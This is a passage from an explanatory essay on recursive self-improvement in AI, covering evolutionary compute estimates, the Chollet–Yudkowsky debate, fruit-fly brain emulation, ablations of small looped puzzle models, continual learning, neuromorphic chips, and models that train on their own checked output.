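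Chalmers defends a shorter version, which he thinks makes a reasonable case. An opponent could still answer that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated for anyone to repeat.

One working brain is enough to show that human-level thinking is physically possible (step 3). Step 5 also depends on how hard it is to find a design, and evolution's having succeeded once is much weaker evidence about that.

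### The cost of repeating evolution

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how much computing power it would take to get intelligence the way nature did, by simulating animals with nervous systems and selecting among them. Insects dominate the count. There are about 10^19 of them, and if each had the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, they would have 10^24 neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to cover all other animals. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 calculations for each second of simulated life. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster than life:

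10^25 neurons × 10^3 calculations × 10^9 = 10^37 calculations a second

They give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 to allow for cruder and more detailed models. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10^16. Ordinary computers were then becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, supercomputers would take about a century to reach the bottom of the range.

Engineers could avoid much of this work. Much of natural selection acted on other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. A programmer can use electricity instead of evolving a metabolism, and can test a simulated animal with puzzles instead of simulating its whole life. Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether such savings would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. More computation would be needed if the simulated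 world had to be physically realistic.

Repeating evolution is therefore an unpromising plan, but AI developers do not need to do it. They train language models on text that people wrote, so the models start from what evolution and human culture have already produced.

### Whether intelligence was a fluke

If only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produced human-level intelligence, the inhabitants of that planet would still see that evolution had succeeded there, just as they would if it succeeded almost everywhere. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect, because only planets where evolution produced intelligent life have anyone to observe the result. Our own existence may therefore be poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce, though the effect does not cast doubt on whether human-level machines are physically possible.

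How poor it is depends on an unresolved dispute about probability. Imagine that a coin toss determines whether ten people or a thousand people exist, and that you are one of them. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you had been picked at random from the people who exist, so your existence is no evidence about how the coin landed. Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence favours the outcome with more people, here by a hundred to one. Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption favours, by a factor of about 10^1000, the view that intelligence evolves easily, which would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. But it also implies that anyone who gives any chance at all to an infinite population of observers like themselves should be certain that such a population exists. Some people regard that as a good reason to reject the assumption.

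Those who reject it have to look at evolutionary events that human existence did not require. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever independently. So it was probably not a fluke that animals with simple nervous systems evolved into fairly clever ones. Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems themselves evolved only once, so luck may have played a part in that earlier step. Luck may also have mattered later, since no other surviving lineage has reached human-level intelligence.

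The timing of evolution on Earth also suggests how many improbable steps intelligence required. The economist Robin Hanson compared evolution to someone who has one hour to open a series of locks by trial and error. Among those who succeed, the hard locks all take about the same time, even if one would normally take ten hours and another a million years, and about as much time is left at the end of the hour. Earth probably has about a billion years left before the Sun makes it uninhabitable. If evolution had needed seven very improbable steps, only 21 percent of planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did, so it probably did not need many more than seven. The same model suggests that at most one of these steps came in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

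Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record should make human-level AI seem more feasible, although it does not rule out that intelligence was very hard to evolve. An intelligence explosion also requires Chalmers's proportionality thesis to be true, and the existence of brains is not evidence for that thesis.

Our species has had general intelligence for roughly 300,000 years without redesigning its brain. Chalmers points out that reproduction reliably creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot keep refining the method to get ever cleverer children. Evolution produced more intelligent animals from less intelligent ones, but none of those animals designed its descendants. These precedents are only weak evidence against self-improving machines, because people have never been able to copy their brains or edit them at will. Yampolskiy lists both abilities among the advantages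 software would have.

### Culture improves the tools

People have become far more capable while their brains have stayed much the same. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from *techne*, a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technology. A Roman clerk who had to multiply XLVII by XXIX would probably have used a counting board. A schoolchild today can do it on paper because someone invented better numerals.

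Some inventions also make further inventions easier. A better lathe cuts more accurate screws, which can be used to build an even better lathe. Writing and printing let people start from far more knowledge than they could have worked out in a lifetime. This accumulation of knowledge and methods over generations is called *cumulative culture*, and it is the best precedent for a mind that improves its own abilities.

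Culture has changed the tools and notes people use but left their brains almost unchanged, which is like improving a present-day AI agent's harness while barely changing its weights. This suggests that an agent could gain a great deal by writing itself better tools and notes, even if nobody retrained the model. Yampolskiy classes researchers' use of better software to build better AI as *indirect* recursive improvement, because the researchers remain "unenhanced". An AI that could retrain itself would be changing its weights, whereas people have had to leave their brains as they were.

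Culture is weaker evidence that the gains compound. Economic growth sped up over the past few thousand years, but the population also grew, so there were more people to invent things. Each person also has to spend decades learning what others already know, which makes the generation time very long. A trained model and the knowledge it contains can be copied in minutes.

### Chollet's case against an explosion

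Chollet, whose definition of intelligence underlies the ARC-AGI tests, used this history to argue against Good's idea in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). Yudkowsky quoted the essay and answered it point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

Chollet began by claiming that intelligence depends on its situation. A human brain comes prepared for a human body and upbringing, and he doubted that a newborn's brain would survive more than a few days in the body of an octopus. Clever people who grew up 10,000 years ago had few words and no writing, so they could do little with their talent. He therefore compared improving a brain without improving its surroundings to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and leaving everything else unchanged. Most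 human intelligence, he argued, lies outside the skull, in books, tools and institutions. In his view, no single person could build an AI more intelligent than a human, though civilisation might, and an AI would likewise be only one contributor to a shared effort.

On this view, recursive self-improvement began long ago, so we can examine its record. Science produces better methods for doing science, yet Chollet judged that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, and that medicine had progressed at a steady rate for decades. He attributed this to bottlenecks. As knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and their fields narrow, and the parts of a larger system are harder to coordinate. In a later AI Podcast interview, *François Chollet*, he accepted that recursive self-improvement is real but said that it does not typically lead to an explosion, because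 improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied, much as Hall had to the objection about inductive bias, that a method only has to do well in the world it is in. A rule that always gives a coin a 73 percent chance of landing heads is ideal for a coin with that bias and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession instead gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, so after four heads in a row it gives 5/6. Within a few hundred tosses it gets close to the right answer for a coin with any bias, which makes it more general for practical purposes. People are more general still, since they have walked on the Moon, which evolution did not prepare them to do.

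Chollet argued that if brains were decisive, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are so alike that the differences between them don't show the limits of other kinds of mind, just as the cleverest chimpanzee's inability to build a rocket was not evidence that people couldn't build one.

Yudkowsky's main example against the argument from civilisation was AlphaGo Zero. People had built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and no individual could have reinvented it, but the program surpassed all of it in three days of playing itself. He saw no strong reason why a more general system could not do the same with scientific reasoning, though he allowed that someone might find one. A likely reason is that science lacks an equally clear evaluator, since a game of Go has a definite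 winner but researchers can disagree about what an experiment showed.

Their clearest disagreement is about bottlenecks. Chollet wrote that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster while their computers stayed the same, and guessed that progress might be 50 times as fast. By Amdahl's formula, a 50-fold speedup would require that thinking and other work that speeds up with it originally took about 98 percent of the time. If the share were half, progress would not quite double. Researchers could raise the share by choosing smaller experiments, as Yudkowsky expected them to. The actual share can be measured in AI laboratories, but neither writer had measured it.

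Yudkowsky called the claim that self-improving systems progress linearly "falsified by a graph of world GDP". However, he broadly agreed with Chollet about the recent history of science, and blamed bureaucracy and the need for every new scientist to start from nothing. Economic output and scientific progress are different quantities, so both men could be right about their own examples. If science has advanced steadily while the number of scientists has risen many times over, each scientist now contributes less, which supports Chollet's view that progress gets harder. But progress need not stay linear if researchers could be copied as software can be. Chollet gives good reasons to expect bottlenecks, but not to expect that they would always be severe enough to prevent acceleration.

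### How far brain emulation has come

A *whole-brain emulation* is a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to roughly reproduce the behavior of the brain's owner. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into recording the activity of neurons, mapping their connections, and building computer models from the results. A complete map of the connections is called a *connectome*.

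| Animal | Approximate number of neurons | What researchers have mapped |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a tiny worm | 302 | The whole nervous system |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | A whole female brain, and a male brain with its nerve cord |
| Mouse | 70 million | Small pieces of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | Smaller pieces still |

The female fly map dates from 2024. The male map followed in 2026 and covers about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). The next large target is the mouse. In 2023, a report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to check the computer's tracing of each neuron would cost another $7–21 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now estimates about five years and $100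 million, thanks to three advances. A swellable polymer enlarges brain tissue twentyfold, so light microscopes can do work that used to need electron microscopes. Protein labels give each neuron its own colour. The AI program PATHFINDER does much of the checking.

Brain simulation is less advanced than these maps might suggest. In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems claimed the first emulation of a whole brain that controls a body. Its fly model has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) describes how it works. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total passes a threshold. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in a virtual world, such as contact with food, into input for sensory neurons. It then uses the activity of a few output neurons to move a virtual body with 87 joints. Two kinds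 of neuron control turning, another sets the forward speed, and another extends the mouthparts.

Eon built on a brain model, published by Philip Shiu and colleagues in 2024, that correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes and which are needed to start feeding (Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*). Eon added the link between brain and body, which it had not released when it made the claim, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. Since so few neurons steer the body, the software between brain and body must produce much of the walking.

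An experiment from August 2026 shows why that matters. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) and three colleagues connected the wiring of a worm to the virtual body of a fly. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the virtual fly walked very much like a real one. A worm has no legs, so the walking came from the training and revealed nothing about either animal. Lifelike behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a simulation works like the brain it is based on.

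The same caution applies to the online demonstrations of virtual flies playing video games that appeared after the release of the male map. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the code behind the demonstrations he could find and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations lacked a complete loop from sensation to movement. The fly that appeared to play Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had trained heavily on one song, could not play others and made little use of what it saw.

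Researchers still lack many of the numbers they need. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not exactly how strongly one affects another. In Eon's model, an AI program had to infer whether each connection excites or inhibits. A connectome also records only one moment in a brain that was changing as it learned. An emulated scientist would need the rules for those changes, or it could never learn from an experiment.

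### What a working emulation would change

A working emulation of a human brain would show that machines can match human intelligence, at least in what they do. If it did mathematics as well as the person it copied, it would be a direct counterexample to the conclusion of the Lucas–Penrose argument. It would also make the luck of evolution irrelevant, because its makers would have copied a successful design without having to find one or even understand how intelligence works.

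A brain emulation would not automatically lead to anything more intelligent. Chalmers notes that beyond a certain point, a more accurate emulation is only a more faithful copy. He suggests that its makers could run it on faster hardware, which would give the same mind more time, or run many copies as a team. They could also use it to study how the brain works, or edit it. They could then test each edit and keep or discard it, in the same loop that a software agent uses.

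Choosing the edits would still be difficult, because copying a brain doesn't reveal what to change. Asimov Press expects the first human emulation within the next few decades. AI systems built in other ways can already edit their own code, so they may well provide the first test of the self-improvement loop.

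## Tests of brain-inspired architectures and chips

A *brain-inspired architecture* is a model or chip whose design copies some feature of nervous systems, loosely or closely, without emulating the whole brain.

- **Ancestry.** In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron, from which the artificial neurons in today's language models descend. *Replay* is another loose borrowing. Sleeping animals' brains repeat recent patterns of activity, and some game-playing programs likewise store past moves and train on them again.
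- **Algorithms.** Some designs imitate how the brain seems to process information. They feed results back into the same network (recurrence), run different parts at different speeds, or keep learning while in use.
- **Hardware.** Neuromorphic chips imitate the brief pulses, or spikes, that neurons send each other.

Almost every current model descends from brain-inspired designs, so that ancestry can't explain why one design beats another. Brain-like algorithms and hardware are easier to assess, because researchers can replace the brain-like part and measure the difference.

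### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The clearest test concerns a small puzzle-solving model from Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, argued that transformers have too few layers for hard reasoning, and that the brain gets around this by having slow regions guide fast ones. Their model, HRM, has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. It works like this:

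1. The fast module works on the puzzle for two steps while the slow module's state stays fixed.
2. The slow module updates once, using the result, which gives the fast module a new starting point.
3. After two such cycles, the model produces a complete answer and estimates whether to stop.
4. If it continues, it starts again from its current state, up to 16 times in all. This is the *outer loop*.

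Training adjusts the weights after every pass through the outer loop.

HRM has only 27 million weights and learned from about 1,000 examples of each kind of puzzle. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, an earlier test in Chollet's series, shows two or three examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver must apply the same rule to a new grid. HRM solved 40.3 percent of the puzzles, compared with 34.5 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini-high.

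Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the brains of mice. They used the participation ratio, a measure of how many independent directions a network's activity varies in:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ², where each λ is the amount of variation in one direction

The ratio is 10 if activity varies equally in ten directions, and 1 if it all varies in one direction. After training on Sudoku, HRM's slow module had a ratio of about 90 and its fast module about 30. The two ratios were almost the same before training, so the difference came from learning. In the mouse cortex, the ratio is also larger in higher regions than in lower ones, by a factor of about 2.25. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, so HRM's resemblance to the mouse cortex may not be the reason it can solve puzzles.

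### What happened without the hierarchy

In August 2025, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported that HRM scored 32 percent on hidden puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and 2 percent on those from the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to see how much it contributes.

| What ARC Prize changed | Effect on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles |
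|---|---|
| Replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Score within about 5 points of HRM's |
| Trained with two passes through the outer loop instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Trained with eight passes instead of one | Score doubled |
| Trained only on the example grids from the test puzzles, without the other 560 puzzles | 31 percent instead of 41 |
| Made 300 rotated, flipped or recoloured copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no change |

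The hierarchy therefore contributed at most a few points. Even that may overstate its value, because HRM used more computation than the transformer, which ARC Prize had not tuned. Most of the gain came from the outer loop, mainly through its effect on training. A model trained with 16 passes scored over 15 points higher on its first answer than one trained with a single pass.

The ablations also cast doubt on how general HRM's reasoning was. Its training data included the example grids that came with the test questions, though not the answers to those questions. HRM also identified each puzzle by a code and could not attempt a puzzle whose code was not in the training data.

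*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) then presented a smaller model, built at Samsung, that drops the hierarchy. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a single two-layer network. It keeps a current answer and a set of working notes, updates the notes six times, then uses them to revise the answer.

| | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 27 million | 7 million (5 million for Sudoku) |
| Networks | Two, with four layers each | One, with two layers |
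| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Very hard Sudokus | 55.0% | 87.4% |
| Large mazes | 74.5% | 85.3% |

When Jolicoeur-Martineau gave TRM separate networks for notes and answers, its Sudoku score fell from 87.4 to 82.4 percent. Restoring HRM's training method instead lowered the score to 56.5 percent. HRM's method traces errors back only through the last update of each module, while TRM's traces them through a full cycle of updates. Wang and colleagues had defended HRM's shortcut partly by arguing that the brain probably does not trace errors back through long histories, but the less brain-like method worked much better in this test.

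TRM won first prize for papers in the foundation's 2025 competition, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), but it shares HRM's main weakness. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that TRM's accuracy fell to zero without the right puzzle code, and that almost 11 points of its score came from voting among its answers to many altered copies of each puzzle. Large models were also ahead by then. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's own comparison, xAI's Grok 4, which has more than 200,000 times as many weights, scored 66.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1.

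Later studies mostly support the case against the hierarchy. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) compared shared and separate modules in models of equal size. The shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and the Game of Life simulation. The two designs performed almost equally in arithmetic. Their best model, which shares one module and keeps its updates small and steady, reached 59.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 with 13.6 million weights.

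One of HRM's brain-like ideas has done better. TRM had lost 15.5 points on Sudoku when Jolicoeur-Martineau merged its notes and answer into a single state, which suggested that it needed two. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, managed with one by letting different parts of it change at different speeds. Each number in the state follows the rule

new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × network's output

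The fastest numbers have an a of 1, so each step replaces them completely, while the slowest have an a of 1/49, so each step changes them only slightly. The model reads its answer only from the slower half. This version solved 91.2 percent of the Sudokus, compared with 81.9 percent when every number changed at the same moderate speed and 55.0 percent when every number changed at full speed.

Using several timescales therefore helped on Sudoku, even without separate modules for planning and details. Glass and colleagues offer an engineering explanation, that letting the answer change only slowly makes it harder for the model to memorise its training puzzles. They also note that older recurrent networks used the same kind of averaging.

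None of these models is close to doing AI research. Each learns to solve one kind of puzzle, and a language model that can run code could write an ordinary Sudoku solver instead. The puzzle results show that running a small network many times can make up for having few weights.

### Looped models and GPT-6 Astra

HRM and TRM are *looped models*, which send their intermediate results through the same layers repeatedly. This lets them carry out a longer chain of dependent steps before answering. HRM's modules have four layers each. It makes six module updates in each pass through the outer loop and up to 16 passes, so its longest chain is 4 × 6 × 16 = 384 layers. TRM has only two layers but makes 21 updates per pass, so its longest chain is 2 × 21 × 16 = 672 layers.

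Reasoning models extend their computation by writing out intermediate steps. Wang and colleagues call this a "crutch" because one wrong step can ruin the rest. A looped model instead reuses its layers, so it can revise its whole internal state before it writes anything. The brain also feeds signals back into the same circuits, but looping does not depend on that comparison. Computer scientists described a looped model, the Universal Transformer, in 2018.

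OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be a looped model. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers whose writers had early access to Astra, described the model as "lightly looped" at its launch. The article does not specify which layers Astra reuses or how often, gives no evidence, and does not attribute the description to OpenAI. The description alone does not establish that Astra has looped layers, let alone that they explain its scores.

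### Learning that lasts

A self-evolving AI has to carry what it gains in one round into the next. A language model can use a fact it reads during a conversation, but its weights do not change, so it loses the fact when the conversation ends unless the harness has saved it. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep their old memories but cannot form lasting new ones.

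Developers could keep training the model on the new data it encounters, but new training often damages old abilities, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to single digits and then to add two. While it was learning to add two, it quickly lost the ability to add one.

A model can forget an old answer while learning a new one, even when some setting of its weights would get both right. Suppose a model with two weights, a and b, answers every question x with a × x + b. It starts with a = 2 and b = 0, and has already learned to answer 2 when x is 1. Now it has to learn to answer 6 when x is 2. Training on the new question alone moves the weights to a = 2.8 and b = 0.4, which makes the new answer correct but changes the old one from 2 to 3.2. The weights a = 4 and b = −2 would get both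 right, but the model would need to train on the old question as well to find them.

Both lessons in this example use the same weights. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) proves that a simplified predictor forgets for a similar reason. When the predictor trained on new data from one broad category, it forgot the others only because all the categories shared one component. Holding that component fixed, or using a design without it, prevented the forgetting. But sharing weights is often useful because it lets a model apply what it learned in one subject to another.

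Forgetting can keep a system's improvements from compounding. Suppose each round teaches a system 10 new skills but erases a tenth of those it already had. Its total will level off near 100 skills, where each round erases as many as it adds. If the erased skills include some that it needs for research, later rounds will also produce less. A system whose artificial neurons closely resembled real ones would have the same problem if it forgot this quickly.

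Developers can work around forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, training a fresh model on everything, or leaving the weights alone and having the agent save notes. A self-evolving system therefore doesn't need continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills without losing old ones. But retraining a large model takes much longer than adjusting one in use, so a good method of continual learning could greatly shorten the generation time.

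### Nested Learning and Hope

Nested Learning, which researchers at Google and Columbia University introduced in 2025, is an attempt to design such a method. Behrouz and colleagues begin with how the brain turns short-term memories into lasting ones, by stabilising them soon after they form and later replaying them during sleep. The brain also works at several speeds, from fast gamma waves to slow delta waves. A standard transformer works only at the two extremes of speed. Its attention layers respond to every new word, while the weights that hold its long-term knowledge never change after training.

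Their model, Hope, adds intermediate update speeds. It has a chain of memory blocks, and the blocks that update less often retain more. If a fast block loses something, the model may be able to recover it from a slower one.

Hope also adjusts how it learns. Leaving out one term, each of its fast memories changes by the rule

new memory = α × old memory − η × error gradient

Here α determines how much the memory keeps, and η determines how strongly it responds to the latest error. Designers set numbers like these in most models, but in Hope, small networks calculate both from the text the model is reading. These networks also produce the targets that the memory should learn, and they update themselves in the same way.

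Behrouz and colleagues tested Hope on three text-classification tasks in which new categories arrived in stages, and it was more accurate than the methods they compared it with. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) report in *Introducing Nested Learning* that Hope also predicted text better than a standard transformer and two newer designs. They call it a proof of concept and hope it will help people build self-improving AI.

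Most of this evidence comes from Hope's inventors. *HOPE*, an unofficial reproduction with 30.6 million weights, notes that they have released no code or trained model. The successor *VisionHOPE* (2026) applies the same idea to images and limits the size of each update. It includes a proof that errors cannot grow from one step to the next. Such limits are useful because a system that changes its own learning rule can easily become unstable.

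Hope, which its designers call "self-modifying", changes far less of itself than a self-evolving AI would need to. It changes its memories and some of its learning rates, but it keeps the architecture that people chose and does not search for a better one. It always uses prediction error to evaluate a change. Its designers also concentrated on the first stage of memory and left the sleep-like stage for later.

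### Neuromorphic chips

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than a single data-centre chip. Ordinary chips use much of their energy moving weights between memory and processor, and they usually multiply even when one of the numbers is zero. A neuromorphic chip keeps memory next to its processing units, and each unit sends signals only when active. If only 5 percent of the units are active at a given moment, the chip can in principle skip 95 percent of the work.

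In 2024, Intel combined 1,152 of its Loihi 2 neuromorphic chips in Hala Point, a machine at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Hala Point has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and uses at most 2,600 watts. SpiNNaker2, from the Technical University of Dresden and its partners, puts 152 small processors on each chip. SpikingBrain, a pair of language models from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, uses spiking artificial neurons but runs on ordinary graphics processors (GPUs).

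| System | What the researchers ran | Reported result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | An artificial test network, fed random noise, with nine in ten connections removed | Over 15 trillion operations a second per watt | Intel says this matches or beats GPUs and ordinary processors |
| Loihi 2 | A language model with 370 million weights (Steven Abreu and colleagues, 2025) | Up to 3 times the speed for half the energy | Transformers on a small GPU for portable devices |
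| SpiNNaker2 | A small language model (Khaleelulla Khan Nazeer and colleagues, 2023) | Equal accuracy, with less energy when handling one input at a time | An LSTM for accuracy, conventional hardware for energy |
| SpikingBrain | A language model with 7 billion weights, given an input of 4 million tokens | First word over 100 times sooner | A standard transformer of similar size |

None of these results demonstrates a new ability. SpiNNaker2's language model matched an LSTM, a type of network that transformers had already replaced. SpikingBrain's speed came mainly from a simpler form of attention, in which doubling the length of a text roughly doubles the computation, rather than quadrupling it as in standard attention. Its developers had no neuromorphic chip to run it on, so they could only estimate how much energy its spikes might save.

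More efficient computation could still help an improvement loop by allowing more experiments. But these tests mostly measured the resources needed to run finished models, and AI research also requires training new ones. Spiking networks are harder to train because each neuron either fires or does not. A slight change to a weight often leaves the output the same, so it doesn't show which way the weight should be adjusted. Researchers use approximations to work around this, but mostly on fairly small networks.

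Loihi 2 also allows connections to change while a network is running. That could eventually matter more for self-evolution than saving energy, but none of the comparisons in the table tests it.

### A workspace that nobody designed

Brain-like organisation can also appear in a model without anyone designing it. In July 2026, Anthropic reported finding an example in a language model, a structure resembling the workspace in global workspace theory. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed this theory of consciousness in the 1980s. It holds that many specialised processes in the mind work in parallel, mostly outside awareness, and that a few results at a time enter a common workspace, where all the other processes can use them.

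One explanation is that a system with many specialised parts needs a way to make one part's result available to the rest, and a workspace does this well, so both evolution and training arrive at it. Another explanation is that language models pick up some of the organisation of human thought by learning from human writing. Either way, if ordinary training can produce such a feature, designers may not need to copy it from the brain.

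### The case that something essential is missing

Some prominent researchers think current language models lack something that no amount of further training will supply. Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks and led AI research at Meta for many years, argues that they lack a *world model*, an internal model that predicts the results of an action. For example, a child who sees a glass near the edge of a table can foresee that a push would make it fall. LeCun thinks machines will learn to make such predictions mainly from video and other sensory data, by predicting the important features of what comes next and ignoring unpredictable details. He also wants them to have lasting memory and the ability to plan.

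LeCun has also argued that language models are bound to go wrong in long answers because they produce one word at a time. If each word has a 1 percent chance of making the answer wrong, the chance that a 100-word answer is right is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The calculation assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. Reasoning models sometimes detect errors and backtrack, and an agent can run its code and fix what fails, so the chance of a good result can be much higher.

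Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who founded the brain-research company Numenta, proposes in *A Thousand Brains* (2021) that the neocortex contains many thousands of similar columns, each of which learns models of objects by sensing them from different positions. In his theory, the columns identify an object by a kind of vote. He concludes that an intelligent machine must learn continuously through movement. A research project based on his theory has built a system that recognises several dozen household objects and can learn new ones without forgetting the old, but the system is far from being able to design software.

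If LeCun and Hawkins are right about movement and the physical world, their criticism applies more to robots and factories than to AI research. An agent that edits a training program and reads the results already acts on code and sees the consequences. Their points about planning and lasting memory matter more for the self-improvement loop, since a research project may last months and depend on what was learned along the way. But neither has to work as it does in the brain, because search programs can plan and a harness can keep notes.

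So far, the brain has been more useful as a source of ideas than as a design to copy. Looping and multiple timescales helped small models solve puzzles, but HRM's hierarchy contributed little and its brain-like training shortcut made its results worse. A model probably does not need to copy the brain closely to do AI research, because the models that now do some of that research were not built that way. The tests provide less evidence about whether copying would help, since most of them used models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so small tests may have missed a similar advantage in some brain-inspired design.

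## Experiments in which models train on their own output

When a model trains on its own output, its gains are stored in its weights and carry over to the next round. The first major successes with this method were in board games, where a program can generate as many games as it needs and the rules determine the winner.

### Self-play from the rules alone

AlphaGo Zero started in 2017 with a random network and the rules of Go. Each round of training went like this:

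1. The network looks at a position and estimates how promising each move is and who will win.
2. A search uses these estimates to explore likely continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays whole games against itself, choosing every move by search.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first choices resemble the search's choices and its predictions resemble the actual results.
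5. The new network plays 400 games against the old one and replaces it if it wins more than 55 percent.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaZero, dropped the fifth step and updated one network continuously. It learned chess, shogi and Go from their rules. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a leading program, after about four hours of training, using thousands of specialised chips to generate games.

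The search always gave the network something better to imitate, and the result at the end of a game was always correct. But even a perfect evaluator can score only games that are played. In 2023, researchers reported a program that won over 97 percent of its games against KataGo, a Go program that learned largely by self-play and is far stronger than any person. The program won by getting KataGo into positions where it lost large groups of stones, and amateur players could use the same strategy. KataGo had probably encountered few such positions in its own games, so it fell short on the condition Schaul calls coverage.

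### Sample, check, retrain

A language model that answers a question has no final score to tell it whether it won. The simplest substitute is an answer key. *STaR* (2022), by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, used one in a loop that most later methods resemble:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer to each question.
2. A program keeps the reasoning that led to the correct answer.
3. Where the model failed, it sees the correct answer and writes reasoning that leads to it.
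4. The model trains on everything the program kept, and the loop repeats.

The starting model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. After 16 rounds on addition problems, it got 89.5 percent right, compared with 76.3 percent for the same model trained on sums without reasoning. On commonsense questions, it reached 72.5 percent, compared with 60 percent when it trained on the answers alone.

A model can improve by training on its own correct answers only if it already gets some right. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get started even on arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions are also a problem, because bad reasoning reaches the right answer half the time and passes the filter for correct answers. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that the method also often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right.

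### What a check can buy

Filtering works best when checking an answer is easier than producing one. A completed Sudoku takes a minute to check, though solving it may take an hour. Researchers call this difference the *generation–verification gap*.

Suppose a model answers questions correctly 30 percent of the time, and a check gives the right verdict 90 percent of the time, on correct and incorrect answers alike. For 1,000 answers:

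| | Answers | Accepted by the check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 300 | 270 |
| Incorrect | 700 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 340 |

Seventy-nine percent of the accepted answers are correct. A successor that imitated them perfectly would raise accuracy from 30 to 79 percent without anyone supplying answers.

The same calculation starting from 79 percent gives 97 percent after a second round and 99.7 percent after a third. But this assumes that the check makes new mistakes each time, and a program or a trained judge tends to repeat its mistakes. In that case, the 70 incorrect answers are of kinds the check wrongly accepts, and the successor has learned to produce those kinds. The check accepts everything in the second round, so the successor scores 100 percent by that check while its true accuracy stays at 79 percent. More rounds with the same check change nothing, but a second check with different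 weaknesses could raise the accuracy to 97 percent.

The same check is much less useful on hard questions. If the model is right only 1 percent of the time, most answers that pass the check are wrong, just as most changes a judge accepts are bad when good ones are rare.

The effect of filtering also depends on how the 30 percent success rate is spread across questions. If the model has a 30 percent chance on every question, ten attempts will include a correct answer 97 percent of the time, so the filter can select correct answers to nearly all the questions. If the model always solves the same 30 percent of questions and never the rest, the filter can only select answers to questions the model already solves reliably.

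### Models that judge and teach themselves

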